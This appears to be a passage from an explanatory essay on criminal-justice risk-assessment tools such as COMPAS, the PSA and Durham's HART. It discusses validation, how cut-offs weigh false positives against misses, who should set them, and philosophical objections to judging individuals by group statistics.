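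One of her medical examples helps explain why. Doctors use a score to prioritize patients for liver transplants, and researchers found that women had a 19% higher risk of dying on the waiting list than men with the same score. A doctor could not have seen this from one woman's score, because the problem appears only when someone compares many patients. The remedy is to change the formula for all of them. Likewise, a judge who receives the Wisconsin warning about minority defendants cannot see the problem in one defendant's score.

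Cutts is talking only about the estimate. If a DNA test is 97% accurate, she says, a court should consider that accuracy when deciding guilt, but it should not replace the test's result with its own guess about the match. By the same reasoning, a judge who accepts a risk score can still choose how to respond to it.

Researchers can do much of the checking even when a company keeps its formula secret. They can run the tool on past cases and count its mistakes, overall and for each group. They can also change one answer at a time and see whether the score changes. Scoring two COMPAS files that differed only in the defendant's employment would have shown whether having a job affected the score, which the judge in *Loomis* had no way of knowing.

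Slobogin would borrow a standard from the law of evidence. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 decision of the US Supreme Court, judges consider whether anyone has tested an expert's method and established its error rate. Many courts do not apply this standard at sentencing. He finds that hard to understand, because it applies when one party sues another for money, and years in prison are surely no less important. For a risk-assessment tool, he would require evidence that:

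- the predicted rates are close enough to the observed ones;
- the tool separates high-risk from low-risk people reasonably well;
- researchers have validated it on a population like the one that will face it;
- different assessors give the same person similar scores;
- someone regularly updates all of this.

He admits that phrases such as "reasonably well" leave a lot of room for argument. But lawyers and statisticians could have that argument once, with data in front of them, instead of repeating it at every defendant's hearing.

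Cutts would require more than passing such tests. When a tool predicts what a person will do, she would allow it to use only things the person has done, and only if the person had a fair opportunity to learn that those actions could have this consequence. This is because she thinks people should, where possible, be able to avoid a burden such as prison by choosing how to act. COMPAS fails her test because it uses information such as family background and friends. She would have judges give its scores no weight at all.

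On a strict reading, the PSA would fail too, because it gives defendants extra points for being under 23. Cutts's objection applies equally to officials who rely on the same kinds of facts without a tool. In Wisconsin, for example, the Department of Corrections directs the people who write pre-sentence reports to consider a defendant's intelligence, hygiene and use of public benefits.

### Slobogin's proposal

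Slobogin would reorganise sentencing around the tools. A legislature or sentencing commission would first set a sentence range for each class of crime, based on what offenders deserve. He suggests ten to thirty years for aggravated murder, three to ten for rape or armed robbery, one to five for aggravated assault, one to three for burglary, and up to one year for a typical low-level drug sale. Except for the most serious crimes, people might serve some of this time outside prison.

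The ranges are wide because he doubts that anyone can say exactly what a crime deserves. In a study he ran with Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, people read short descriptions of crimes and chose a punishment for each. For the theft of a pie, the punishments ranged from nothing to four years, even after the researchers removed the most extreme answers.

A judge would put the offender in the right range, and a parole board made up mainly of experts in risk assessment would decide the date of release. The board would release the offender at the bottom of the range unless it found a high risk of violent crime, based on a validated tool, and no community programme would protect the public well enough. A burglar with a range of one to three years would therefore go free after one year unless the board made such a finding, and after three years regardless. The board would also have to review the case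 periodically and require stronger proof of risk as time went on. It could not keep someone longer on the ground that the crime was especially wicked, since the range would already reflect that.

The tool's result would be presumptive, so the board would have to follow it unless there was a good reason not to. The prisoner would have a hearing, usually with a lawyer, and could call witnesses, correct mistakes in the record and challenge improper adjustments to the score. Most general questions about the tool would already have been answered for the whole state, so the prisoner would have much less than a right to argue that the score should not matter.

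Slobogin wants to reduce the number of people in prison. He cites researchers who studied three states and estimated that about half of the prisoners would be released if danger to the public were the only ground for keeping them. He presents the scheme as a hypothesis for states to test. The result would depend on the sentencing ranges, because a legislature that raised every minimum could keep low-risk people in prison for longer, however well the tool worked.

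Slobogin and Cutts both want tools to be controlled before they are used, but they would not approve the same ones. One instrument that Slobogin describes, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, counts whether a person's parents were in the home until the person was sixteen. Cutts's conditions would exclude that instrument even if it predicted violence perfectly.

### Exceptions on listed grounds

Cutts's argument against overrides compares tools and officials across all cases, so it does not deal with the three people in hospital. An official who generally predicts worse than the tool can still be right about them when the official knows why the tool is wrong. Cutts herself says that an individualised decision must not ignore relevant information about the person, which is hard to reconcile with never departing from the score.

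Defenders of fixed rules can reply that officials may make exceptions, but only on grounds set out beforehand. Slobogin would limit exceptions to unique circumstances and obvious anomalies, such as when a man rated as a high risk for violence has since become disabled, or when someone with a low score has made a genuine threat.

Slobogin also suggests a way to tell which other facts an official may use. The designers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide examined about fifty possible factors and kept twelve. They dropped some because they did not predict violence, and it makes no sense for an official to reintroduce them. They dropped others for practical reasons, such as the difficulty of getting the information. If an official does have that information about a particular prisoner, Slobogin thinks it is fair to raise it.

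An authority that adopted this approach would have to word its exceptions carefully. An exception such as "documents show that the defendant could not have attended the earlier hearing" can be checked and covers more than hospital stays. "The defendant missed the earlier hearing because of a hospital stay" would be as narrow as a data field for hospital stays, and "the defendant had a good reason" would allow any hunch that an official could describe as a reason. The authority could also have officials record which exception they used, then count the outcomes and remove the exceptions that made predictions worse. If an exception came up often and proved reliable, designers could add it to the formula, as Grove and Meehl recommended for a formula that lacks useful facts.

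No list of exceptions can include a fact that nobody foresaw. A general exception for unique circumstances would cover it, but an official who finds exceptions too often could rely on it too. Requiring documents and written reasons would make the exception harder to abuse, but would also exclude some true facts that the person cannot prove. The reply therefore reduces the problem without removing it. How much discretion to leave officials depends on whether the exceptions they make are mostly good ones.

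Even a perfect list would not settle how high a risk must be to justify another year in prison. Validation can show that 30% of the people in a risk band commit a violent crime within five years, but not whether 30% is enough. Slobogin wants legislatures and courts to define in law the probability that the state must prove, along with the event, the period and what would happen if the state did not intervene. So on his own account, designers should not set the required probability.

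## The view that cut-offs and consequences are for a public authority to set

Someone has to decide how high the rate attached to a risk score must be before a court detains a person or a pretrial office starts phoning them every week. On this view, a body that answers to the public should decide this before any case arises. A cut-off trades off two kinds of mistake, which harm different people. A false positive harms a defendant who is jailed but would have come to court, while a miss harms a victim, or a court that has gathered witnesses for a hearing the defendant doesn't attend. Statisticians can estimate how many of each mistake a cut-off will produce, but they have no special knowledge of how many of one are worth accepting to prevent one of the other.

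### Working out a cut-off

The choice has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that the event will happen if nobody intervenes, M the harm from a miss, and F the harm from a false positive. Harm of any kind counts, including fear, lost liberty and lost jobs.

If the official leaves the person alone, the expected cost is p × M. If the official intervenes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because the intervention was needless only if the event would not have happened. Intervening is therefore better when

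p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides and dividing by F + M gives

p > F / (F + M)

The cut-off is F / (F + M), where F is how bad a false alarm is and M is how bad a miss is, so it depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. It is 50% if they are equally bad, about 33% if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and 20% if a miss is four times as bad.

The table applies these cut-offs to the invented group of 1,000 defendants, 270 of whom will miss court. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each false positive as 1.

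| Cut-off | People flagged | False positives | Misses | Total cost if a miss counts 1 | If a miss counts 2 | If a miss counts 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 210 | 250 | 460 | 880 |
| 33% | 300 | 160 | 130 | 290 | 420 | 680 |
| 20% | 700 | 460 | 30 | 490 | 520 | 580 |

Each of the three cut-offs does the least total harm under only one set of judgements about how bad each kind of error is. The estimates are the same in every row, so the only reason to flag 600 more people in the bottom row than in the top is a different opinion about how bad a missed hearing is.

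The same calculation can be used to work out how a cut-off weighs the two harms. A court that detains people at 25% is treating a miss as at least three times as bad as a needless detention. Any cut-off implies a weighting like this, even if the authority has never considered it or declines to state one.

This version of the formula generously assumes that the intervention always works and that it does no harm to people who would have had the event. If text messages prevent only half of the missed hearings they are meant to prevent, and a miss is four times as bad as a needless message, the cut-off rises from 20% to 33%. The second assumption is roughly true of text messages but not of jail. If detention is just as bad for people who would have had the event as for everyone else, the cut-off becomes F / M, which is 50% instead of 33% when a miss is twice as bad as a needless detention. An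 authority therefore needs to set a separate cut-off for each treatment, using evidence about what the treatment achieves as well as a view about harm.

### Why not leave it to the judge or the designer?

Suppose one judge thinks a missed hearing is about as bad as a needless detention, and a second judge thinks it is twice as bad. Both accept that the woman from the earlier example belongs in the 40% band, but the first would release her and the second would detain her. Neither has made a mistake about the evidence, so more training or a better tool would not resolve their disagreement. If each judge decides privately how to weigh the two errors, her liberty depends on which judge hears her case, and she may never learn the reason for the decision.

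Designers are in no better position. Geoffrey Barnes, the academic responsible for the technical design of Durham Constabulary's HART, told the University of Cambridge that the real power of machine learning lies in deciding which errors you most want to avoid. Designers can now do this very precisely, but it does not follow that they know which errors a police force ought to avoid.

Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, base the distinction on where authority comes from. Engineers and doctors are allowed to make dangerous decisions mainly because of their professional expertise, while police officers and judges are allowed to because the public has given them that power through law. Yeung and Harkens call this second kind of decision "rights-critical". On their account, a data scientist's expertise gives them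 no right to decide how many harmless people the state may lock up, even if that expertise is as real as a doctor's.

Yeung and Harkens also think that data scientists learn habits that make the problem hard to see. When designers build a model, they leave out whatever does not help it predict, and they tend to leave out the law too. Yeung and Harkens give the example of a home test for skin cancer. A false alarm sends someone to a doctor who finds nothing wrong, while a miss can be fatal, so the designer should set the cut-off to avoid misses. The same caution has a very different effect in criminal justice, where a false alarm can put a person in a cell.

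This argument shows that designers lack the authority to set the ratio, but not which public body has it. A legislature, a police force and a county committee are likely to choose different ratios.

### How Durham set the costs in HART

HART is the best-documented example of a public authority choosing how to weigh mistakes. Custody officers used it to help select people for Checkpoint, the Durham scheme that deferred prosecution. Participants signed a four-month contract with conditions such as not reoffending or attending treatment, and those who kept to it avoided prosecution and a criminal record. HART put each arrested person in one of three classes based on the offences it predicted over the next two years. "High risk" meant a new serious offence, such as robbery or a sexual offence, "moderate" meant only less serious offences, and "low" meant none. Only people in the moderate class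 were eligible for Checkpoint.

*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains that HART was a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The tool had 509 trees, built from about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012 and 34 facts about each person. Each tree was built from a random selection of records and facts and cast one vote for high, moderate or low risk. The person was placed in the class with the most votes.

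An officer using such a tool has no percentage to compare with a cut-off. The designers have to build in the weight given to each kind of error beforehand, and one way is to change the mix of cases the model learns from. If 30% of the people in the data reoffended, the designers can make reoffenders more than 30% of the training cases. The trees will then vote "high" more often, and the officer's screen need not show the adjustment.

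According to Scantamburlo and colleagues, how much weight to give each kind of error was a policy choice in Durham, which senior members of the police force helped make before the model was built. The force treated a "dangerous error", in which someone turned out worse than forecast, as more serious than a "cautious error", in which someone turned out better. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, said the worst error would be to forecast low risk for someone who turned out to be high risk. The finished model made roughly two cautious errors for each dangerous one.

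That two-to-one figure is a ratio of mistakes, and does not mean that Durham thought one kind twice as bad as the other. In the invented group, treating a miss as twice as bad as a false positive produces 160 false positives and 130 misses, a ratio of about 1.2 to one. The number of mistakes of each kind also depends on how common the event is and how well the tool separates people. Someone who wants to know how bad a force considers each kind of mistake has to ask what weight it gave to each.

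*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports a later test of HART on 14,882 custody cases from 2013. HART was right in 62.8% of them, compared with the 68.5% its designers had estimated when they built it. It had rated as high risk 52.7% of the people who went on to commit a serious offence, well below the estimated 72.6%. Urwin and Barnes co-wrote the article, so it is partly an account of HART by the people who made it.

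The weighting produced roughly the balance of extreme errors that Durham wanted. In 108 cases, a person rated low by HART had a serious offence recorded within two years, while in 332 cases a person rated high had no offence at all. But the weighting also made the "high" class very broad. Only about a third of the people in it went on to a serious offence, and most of the rest had less serious ones.

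The weighting may also explain part of a disagreement between HART and the custody officers. For a time, officers made their own forecasts without seeing HART's. Oswald and colleagues report that the two agreed in only 55.5% of cases, which they describe as a clear difference of opinion. In a sample of 888 cases, HART rated 15.1% of people high risk and the officers only 6.4%. But the officers had been asked whether they thought a person would be arrested for a serious offence, and most people would answer yes only if they thought it more likely than not. HART's makers had designed it to rate people high risk on weaker evidence. An officer's forecast and HART's could therefore differ even when both were based on the same estimated chance of a serious offence.

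Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare HART with custody sergeants. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported that HART slightly outperformed the sergeants in a two-year pilot, but overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, and Durham had decided to treat some mistakes as worse than others.

In *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, the campaign group Fair Trials found that Durham police had used HART to assess more than 12,000 people between 2016 and 2021. The group calls the weighting a deliberate overestimate of people's likelihood of reoffending. HART did not give likelihoods, but the criticism is fair as a description of the "high risk" label, because an officer who reads it will probably not guess that two in three such people have no serious offence in the next two years. Durham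 has since stopped using the tool. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, a review of ethical problems by Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), includes HART among four instruments.

### Whether Durham weighed the right mistakes

Yeung and Harkens point out that the errors Durham most wanted to avoid made no difference to who could join Checkpoint. People rated high and people rated low were both excluded, so mistaking one for the other did not change a person's eligibility. The errors that affected eligibility were wrongly placing someone in the moderate class or wrongly leaving someone out of it.

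The 2013 test supports this. HART confused high risk with low risk in about 3% of cases. In about 34%, it made an error that would have changed the person's eligibility. Penalising missed serious offenders more heavily probably made some of these errors more common, because it moves people from the moderate class into the high one. In 10% of all cases, HART rated a person high risk who then had only less serious offences. Checkpoint was meant for such people, but the rating would have excluded them.

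How serious a mistake is depends on what happens to the person as a result. A senior police officer would naturally worry most about a violent offender whom the force had called safe, and the people who decided how heavily HART should weigh each kind of mistake seem to have been thinking about danger in general instead of the decision HART was there to inform. This is a reason for the same body to set both the cut-off and the consequence.

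The event that the tool counts also matters. Yeung and Harkens complain that Durham described HART as predicting offences when its data were about arrests. If an authority decides how serious a miss is with violent crime in mind, but the tool counts every arrest, the cut-off will be too low. They add that in English law an officer could not keep someone in custody solely because a tool predicted another arrest, since a likely arrest is not what the law requires the officer to consider.

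### Whether the constitution already fixes the ratio

Yeung and Harkens think there are limits on the ratio a public body may choose. A criminal court convicts only if it has no reasonable doubt, so some guilty people go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison. In the formula, the law treats F as much larger than M. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 91%.

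Yeung and Harkens extend this reasoning to detention before trial. Because the European Convention on Human Rights protects liberty and the presumption of innocence, they conclude that a tool used for these decisions must treat wrongly calling a harmless person dangerous as far more serious than wrongly calling a dangerous person harmless, and that the public has to bear the extra risk. They would still allow an official to depart from the tool and detain someone whose release would put a particular vulnerable person at substantial risk of domestic violence. HART's makers weighted its errors in the opposite direction. Yeung and Harkens accept that most of the public might prefer that weighting, but consider it an unjustified violation of the rights of people who have not been convicted.

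Under this principle, if a needless detention is twice as bad as a miss, the cut-off is 67%, and nobody in the invented group reaches it. Real tools do not reach it either. Even at the top PSA score for new arrest, the rate was only about 40% in New Mexico and lower in Multnomah County. Anyone who thinks needlessly jailing a person is at least as bad as failing to prevent one new arrest, which might be for shoplifting, must therefore reject jailing people on that score alone. The score could still justify reminders and phone calls.

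There are two good replies to this. First, the presumption of innocence is about whether someone committed the offence charged, while a risk score is about what they may do next, and a person innocent of the charge may still be likely to do what the score predicts. Yeung and Harkens fill the gap with a "presumption of harmlessness", but this is much less settled in law. English law already lets magistrates detain unconvicted people to stop them from offending on bail. Second, the harm of a miss (M) varies enormously, so a rule that misses always matter less cannot be right for every event a tool might predict. For a killing, M might be a hundred times the harm of a month in jail, which would put the cut-off at about 1%.

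The argument is also weaker against HART than against a tool for bail decisions. Someone whom HART wrongly rated high lost a chance to avoid prosecution, which is serious, but he still had the ordinary protections of a criminal trial, and the rating itself did not put him in custody. The constitutional argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that where liberty is at stake, a low cut-off for a minor event needs a very good justification, and a majority's preference isn't enough.

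### Counties, states and the decision table

The PSA separates the risk estimate from the judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is more clearly than HART did, because its makers leave the decision table to a local policy team. The 22-year-old man described earlier had an arrest score that corresponded to a 34% rate of new arrest in New Mexico. Giving him a weekly phone call implies that preventing a new arrest is worth at least twice the nuisance of needless calls, which few people would dispute. Jailing him on the same 34% would imply that a new arrest is at least twice as bad as needless detention. Because the table is set out in levels, a team can use a low cut-off for phone calls and a far higher one for anything more severe.

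Counties differ in how they write the table, and in California they also differed in which tool they used. In a 2015 survey cited by Faddoul and colleagues, 38% of the counties with pretrial services used a tool from Ohio and 36% used one from Virginia. Others used COMPAS, the PSA or their own tools. In 2018 the state legislature passed Senate Bill 10, which would have abolished cash bail and required every county to use a validated tool. The state's Judicial Council, which would have had to list the acceptable tools, worried that only the PSA seemed to qualify. The law never took effect because voters rejected it in a 2020 referendum.

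Some local differences are justified. One county may offer drug treatment while another has none, and the same score corresponds to different rates in different places. But neither difference is a reason for one county to treat a needless night in jail as less harmful than the next county does. A state could therefore fix the ratio and let each county translate it into scores using its own data. If the ratio gave a cut-off of 50%, the consequence would apply to people with the top PSA score for failure to appear in New Mexico, where just over half of them missed court, but not in Multnomah County, where fewer than half did. The numbers in the two tables would differ because the rates of missed court differ, but defendants in both places would have the same protection.

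This arrangement needs local data, which a jurisdiction lacks when it first adopts the PSA. It also needs a legislature willing to say in public how many needless detentions it would accept to prevent one crime, and legislators may well prefer to leave that question to a committee.

### What the authority cannot see

A public authority sets its cut-off for a typical person, but people vary in how much a mistake would hurt them. Suppose the authority counts a missed hearing as twice as bad as a needless detention, so the cut-off is 33% and the woman in the 40% band is above it. If she is the only person looking after two small children, detention might do twice the usual harm. Doubling F would raise her cut-off to 50%, and she should go home because her risk is below that.

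Unlike Meehl's broken leg, the defendant's children give no reason to revise the predicted chance that she will miss court, so a judge who releases her is not claiming to forecast better than the tool. The evidence that people do badly when they adjust a formula's predictions therefore does not count against exceptions of this kind. Such exceptions are a good reason to leave officials some discretion even if the tool predicts better than any of them.

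A judge who may freely adjust the weight given to each harm is setting the ratio again, which the authority was supposed to do. As with exceptions to the score itself, the authority could limit this by listing the harms a judge may consider, such as losing a job or interrupting medical treatment.

Faddoul and colleagues suggest dividing the work differently. In their design, the Handoff Tree, every prediction comes with an error rate, and the judge takes over the decision when the uncertainty is too high. They hope that showing the error rate will also make judges more critical of recommendations to detain. The design would give judges the cases where the tool is least useful, but someone would still have to set another cut-off, the level of uncertainty at which the judge takes over.

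An authority can also set a cut-off without determining who falls above it. In *State v. Gordon*, a 2018 case from Iowa, one tool with three categories rated a man's risk of another sexual offence as high, while a second tool with five categories rated it as average. If a law had imposed treatment on anyone at "high risk", whoever picked the tool would have determined whether he was treated. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) uses the case to introduce the term "predictive inconsistency", which describes equally defensible choices by designers giving the same person different scores.

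Greene and colleagues do not expect these differences to disappear. They propose that designers record the reasonable alternatives at each step, then recalculate each person's score under different combinations of them. An authority could then see how many people cross its cut-off under one defensible design but not another. Those people would merit closer attention from a judge, because their classification depends on design choices that could reasonably have been different.

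### Budgets, votes and secrecy

A public body may also set the cut-off for reasons that have little to do with the harms. If a pretrial office has enough staff to supervise 100 people, it will be tempted to supervise only the 60% band. Leaving the 40% band alone implies that a missed hearing is no more than one and a half times as bad as needless supervision. Possibly nobody in the office believes that, and the cut-off only reflects the budget. Scarcity is a legitimate reason to help fewer people, but the office should state that reason, or people will take the cut-off for a finding about who is dangerous.

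Political pressure favours more detention. Slobogin argues that officials fear blame for a release that goes wrong more than blame for a needless detention, and this applies at least as strongly to elected officials. Most voters can easily imagine being the victim of a crime but do not expect to be the defendant. A body that answers to the public may therefore give too little weight to the harm to defendants, which is the best argument for the constitutional limits that Yeung and Harkens want.

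Defenders of public control can answer that a bad cut-off set by a legislature or agency is at least public. Newspapers can criticise it, researchers can count the mistakes it causes, and voters can reject it, as California's did with Senate Bill 10. None of this is possible with a ratio that exists only in a judge's head. Courts and regulators sometimes intervene too. Yeung and Harkens describe a Dutch court's ruling against SyRI, a government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud, because it intruded too far on private life. In London, the Information Commissioner found that the police had broken data protection law with the Gangs Matrix, a database that gave people "harm scores", and had neglected their equality duties. Neither decision was about how to weigh false positives against misses, so although they show that outsiders can challenge a public body's tool, they do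 not yet show that outsiders can challenge its cut-off.

The answer also depends on the authority publishing what it has chosen, because outsiders can't object to a ratio they have never seen. London's police, though a public authority, graded people red, amber or green by what they called a "complex scoring system" without publishing the weights, while people on the list faced more stops and searches. Even in Durham's case, outsiders know about the weighting largely because Urwin wrote a master's thesis about the tool and put it online.

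Oswald and colleagues propose a checklist called ALGO-CARE, under which a police force would ask whether it can justify its percentages of false positives and false negatives and, if it takes a precautionary approach to false negatives, why. These are the right questions, but the checklist is guidance for police forces, so a force could answer them to its own satisfaction and go ahead with the tool. Public control would be stronger if the law required an authority to publish each cut-off before using it, with the number of mistakes of each kind it expected and its reasons for accepting them.

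Publishing the ratio would not satisfy everyone, because the formula treats the harm to a wrongly detained person as something that enough prevented crime can outweigh. Greene and colleagues associate this kind of reasoning with utilitarians, who judge a policy by its total effects and are generally willing to accept more false positives for the sake of public safety. Retributivists think that people should lose their liberty only for something they have done, not for being "at risk" of doing something. On their view, a legislature has no right to make this trade-off, even if it debates the ratio at length and sets it out in law.

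## The view that group statistics should not decide what happens to a person

Suppose a risk-assessment tool estimates that two men each have a 40% chance of a new arrest. One is 45, with a steady job and four convictions for theft. The other is 19, with no job and no convictions. If the local rule is to detain anyone at 40% or above, both men will stay in jail until their trials.

The 19-year-old has the more obvious complaint, since his 40% figure does not come from any crime he is known to have committed. Some philosophers and legal scholars think the 45-year-old has a complaint too. They would still object if a judge replaced the formula or if the cut-off were better, because they think nobody may take away a person's liberty based on what similar people did. Others object only to how the court treats the 19-year-old. The two groups disagree about what is wrong with using group statistics.

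### What the right to be treated as an individual protects

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen (2021) sets aside biased data and poor accuracy because they are mostly problems with using tools badly. She asks what would still be wrong with a tool that had neither fault. It would still score a person by the arrest rate among similar people. Jorgensen asks whether the state may act on that rate, which is a separate question from whether the rate is evidence about that person in particular.

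American appeal judges rejected a similar inference in the case of Charles Shonubi, who had smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips. The trial court estimated the total by taking the amount he was carrying when he was caught and multiplying it by eight. He appealed, and the appeal court sent the case back. Prosecutors then offered figures on average seizures from other smugglers at the same airport. Judge Newman sent the case back again because those figures described drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi. The case concerned what he had already done, so it does not settle how courts should treat predictions, but it shows that some judges see a problem with using group statistics against a person even when the statistics are relevant.

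Lawyers often call this a right to be treated as an individual, and Jorgensen considers several things it might mean. It can't just be a right to a more personal decision, because a tool with more variables gives a more personal result. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has pointed out that personal treatment can also leave people worse off, and that it is in some tension with the principle that the law should apply equally to everyone.

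The right may instead protect people's claim to be respected as agents who decide how to act. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1977 that detaining someone on an actuarial prediction, however accurate, is unjust because it denies the person's claim to equal respect. His view rules out detaining either man on the score. Antony Duff, another legal philosopher, holds that the state must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. This presumption protects the 19-year-old while he waits for trial, but the 45-year-old may have lost it by stealing. Jorgensen thinks this is close to the truth but incomplete, because it does not explain what is wrong with using statistics at sentencing, after the court has found the person guilty.

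Her own proposal is that people have a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person who bears their costs, and a good average result is not enough. If other unemployed teenagers commit crimes, that does not weaken this teenager's claim against bearing extra costs. She concludes that a fact about a person may serve as a predictor in criminal law only if it meets three conditions:

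- **Control:** people can deliberately change or avoid it.
- **Transparency:** people can find out that officials use it, and roughly how, so that they can act on this knowledge or campaign against it.
- **Burdens:** if using it imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh the burdens.

The 19-year-old's age clearly fails the control condition. His unemployment probably does too, because Jorgensen wants people to have a real chance of escaping a predictor, and she counts employment status among the measures of social disadvantage. The 45-year-old could have avoided his convictions by not stealing, so her account seems to allow a court to count them if the tool's formula is public. A court could not count arrests that led to no conviction, because she rules out previous contact with the police.

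One objection to transparency is that people could game a published tool by changing the facts it records while continuing to commit crimes. Jorgensen answers that this is a problem only in the narrow case where a fact is loosely connected to crime and people can easily change it without changing their real conduct. If a defendant learns that missed hearings add points and therefore attends the next one, publishing the tool has led to the conduct the court wanted.

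Few tools for predicting street crime could meet all three conditions. Jorgensen doubts that a tool without age, income, education and similar facts would predict well enough to be worth using. Dressel and Farid's research gives her some support. They matched COMPAS using only age and the number of past convictions, and Jorgensen would exclude age.

She is more hopeful about using predictions against fraud, wage theft and other white-collar crime, because one offence can have many victims and the people under suspicion are mostly well off, so extra scrutiny is little more than a hassle for them. This is a good argument for using predictions to choose which companies to audit, but a much weaker one for using them in sentencing, since an extra year in prison is more than a hassle for well-off people too.

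### The argument from choice

Tatiana Cutts, in her chapter for the book edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute, reaches a similar conclusion by adapting an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A city has to remove hazardous waste before it seeps into the water supply, but moving the waste will release chemicals into the air. The officials may go ahead for everyone's safety, but they must first fence off the site and warn people to stay indoors, so that residents have a good chance of avoiding harm.

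Scanlon applies the example to punishment. The state threatens people with prison to keep everyone safe, and in return it owes them clear rules and the opportunity to live a worthwhile life without breaking them. This is why Cutts holds that a tool may count only a person's own actions, and only after fair warning.

Family background fails this test completely. Geddes notes that the first parole prediction tool, developed in 1927, used 21 factors, including the nationality or race of the prisoner's father. No prisoner could have improved their result on that factor by acting differently.

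A friend's criminal record is a harder case, because people choose their friends. Cutts objects that a defendant could never reasonably have suspected that this choice might lead to punishment. The state could answer that objection by announcing that friendship with convicted people will count against a defendant, but this would hardly make the practice fair. The legal scholar Barbara Underwood, whom Jorgensen quotes, argued in 1979 that respect for autonomy also counts against using behaviour that people generally regard as private. So even if the state gives fair warning, it should leave people free to make some choices without having to think about their risk scores.

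The argument from choice is about whether a person had a fair chance to avoid a score, so it does not rule out the use of group statistics. Cutts and Jorgensen can therefore accept the 45-year-old's score, even though his convictions raise it only because other people with similar convictions were often arrested again. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to burden someone because of what similar people did has to object to both men's scores.

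The view also has a practical problem, because removing a fact from a tool still leaves people in groups, and the groups are larger. In the earlier example, recording addresses split the 200 people in the 40% band into 100 with a stable address, at 30%, and 100 without one, at 50%. Many people can't choose to have stable housing, so Jorgensen's test would probably exclude that fact.

Whether this helps the people without housing depends on the cut-off:

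| Cut-off | Does the tool use housing? | People detained | People detained who would have come to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Yes | 100, all without a stable address | 50 |
| 45% | No | None | 0 |
| 35% | Yes | 100, all without a stable address | 50 |
| 35% | No | 200 | 120 |

With a cut-off of 45%, leaving out housing keeps 100 people out of jail but leads to 50 more missed hearings. With a cut-off of 35%, it helps none of the people without housing and sends another 100 people with a stable address to jail, 70 of whom would have come to court. Jorgensen could reply that the burden is at least no longer concentrated on people who are already badly off. That may be fairer in one respect, but the 70 are still worse off. A court that excludes a predictor for fairness needs to reconsider the cut-off at the same time.

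### Objections that include past convictions

Geddes comes closest to explaining why the 45-year-old has been wronged too. In her account, criminal law treats people as able to form intentions, act on them and change how their lives turn out. A predictive tool instead infers their future from people around them or from what she calls "the dead hand of their own past". She objects to both inferences because people can diverge from their own record as well as from their statistical peers.

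In her concert example, 99% of the audience got in without paying, and a court convicts you on that statistic alone, even though you bought a ticket. Your own conduct made no difference to the verdict, so you have less reason to buy a ticket next time. Similarly, an algorithm that set British pupils' grades during the coronavirus pandemic would not give a pupil a higher grade than the school had previously achieved, however good that pupil's own work was.

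The concert example concerns blame for a past act. Geddes accepts that predicting the future is a different task, but she thinks the same moral objection applies. She adds that prison removes the person's chance to prove the prediction wrong. If a man with a high score never reoffends, the tool's users record an error in the model, even though everyone should have wanted him not to reoffend.

Part of this objection concerns how a tool treats old convictions, which designers could change. The 45-year-old may have the same score he had after his last theft at 22, despite obeying the law for the 23 years since. A tool that let convictions expire would avoid this, but it would still predict what he will do from what other people have done. Geddes does not ask courts to ban such tools. She also doubts the traditional view that individuals determine their own actions, because crime has social causes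 that no individual controls.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), a group of computer scientists and information scholars, object to both men's scores for other reasons in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about the person based on that prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for examples and studied eight in depth, including COMPAS. They found concrete or partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight, and concluded that such systems are illegitimate by default. They would require a tool's developers and users to show that it does no harm, rather than expect campaigners to prove that it does.

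They ask readers to imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk evaluation. A model predicts each applicant's chance of an accident, partly from wealth and neighbourhood. Families move house to get better scores, and a teenager who fails can't find out why, so an appeal is hopeless. Most readers will agree this is a bad policy. But a minimum age is also based on a group statistic, since many 15-year-olds would drive safely. The minimum age seems fairer mainly because everyone knows the rule and everyone who lives long enough will meet it. The example therefore supports Jorgensen and Cutts better than it supports a ban on group statistics.

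One of the seven flaws, that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, matters especially for detention. Supporters of predictive tools compare some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where you only need to predict rain because the umbrella does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real decision about people that works like this. On their website, they cite 2016 research suggesting that higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely. A correct prediction that a man will be arrested again therefore does not show that the court should set higher bail or jail him.

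This objection is less absolute than Dworkin's. The 2024 version of *Against Predictive Optimization* says the flaws cause these systems to fail "on their own terms", which roughly means that they do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. If a developer showed that a tool did deliver them, the paper's case against that tool would be much weaker, but Dworkin would still object to detaining the two men.

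### Do officials reason from groups too?

Judges generalise without risk scores too, from defendants they remember, newspaper stories and stereotypes. *Differences That Make a Difference*, a philosophical study of profiling, calls such reasoning a universal feature of human thought. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that there is nothing intrinsically wrong with it. If he is right, a risk tool differs from a judge mainly in that people can inspect its generalisations, provided its makers publish the formula.

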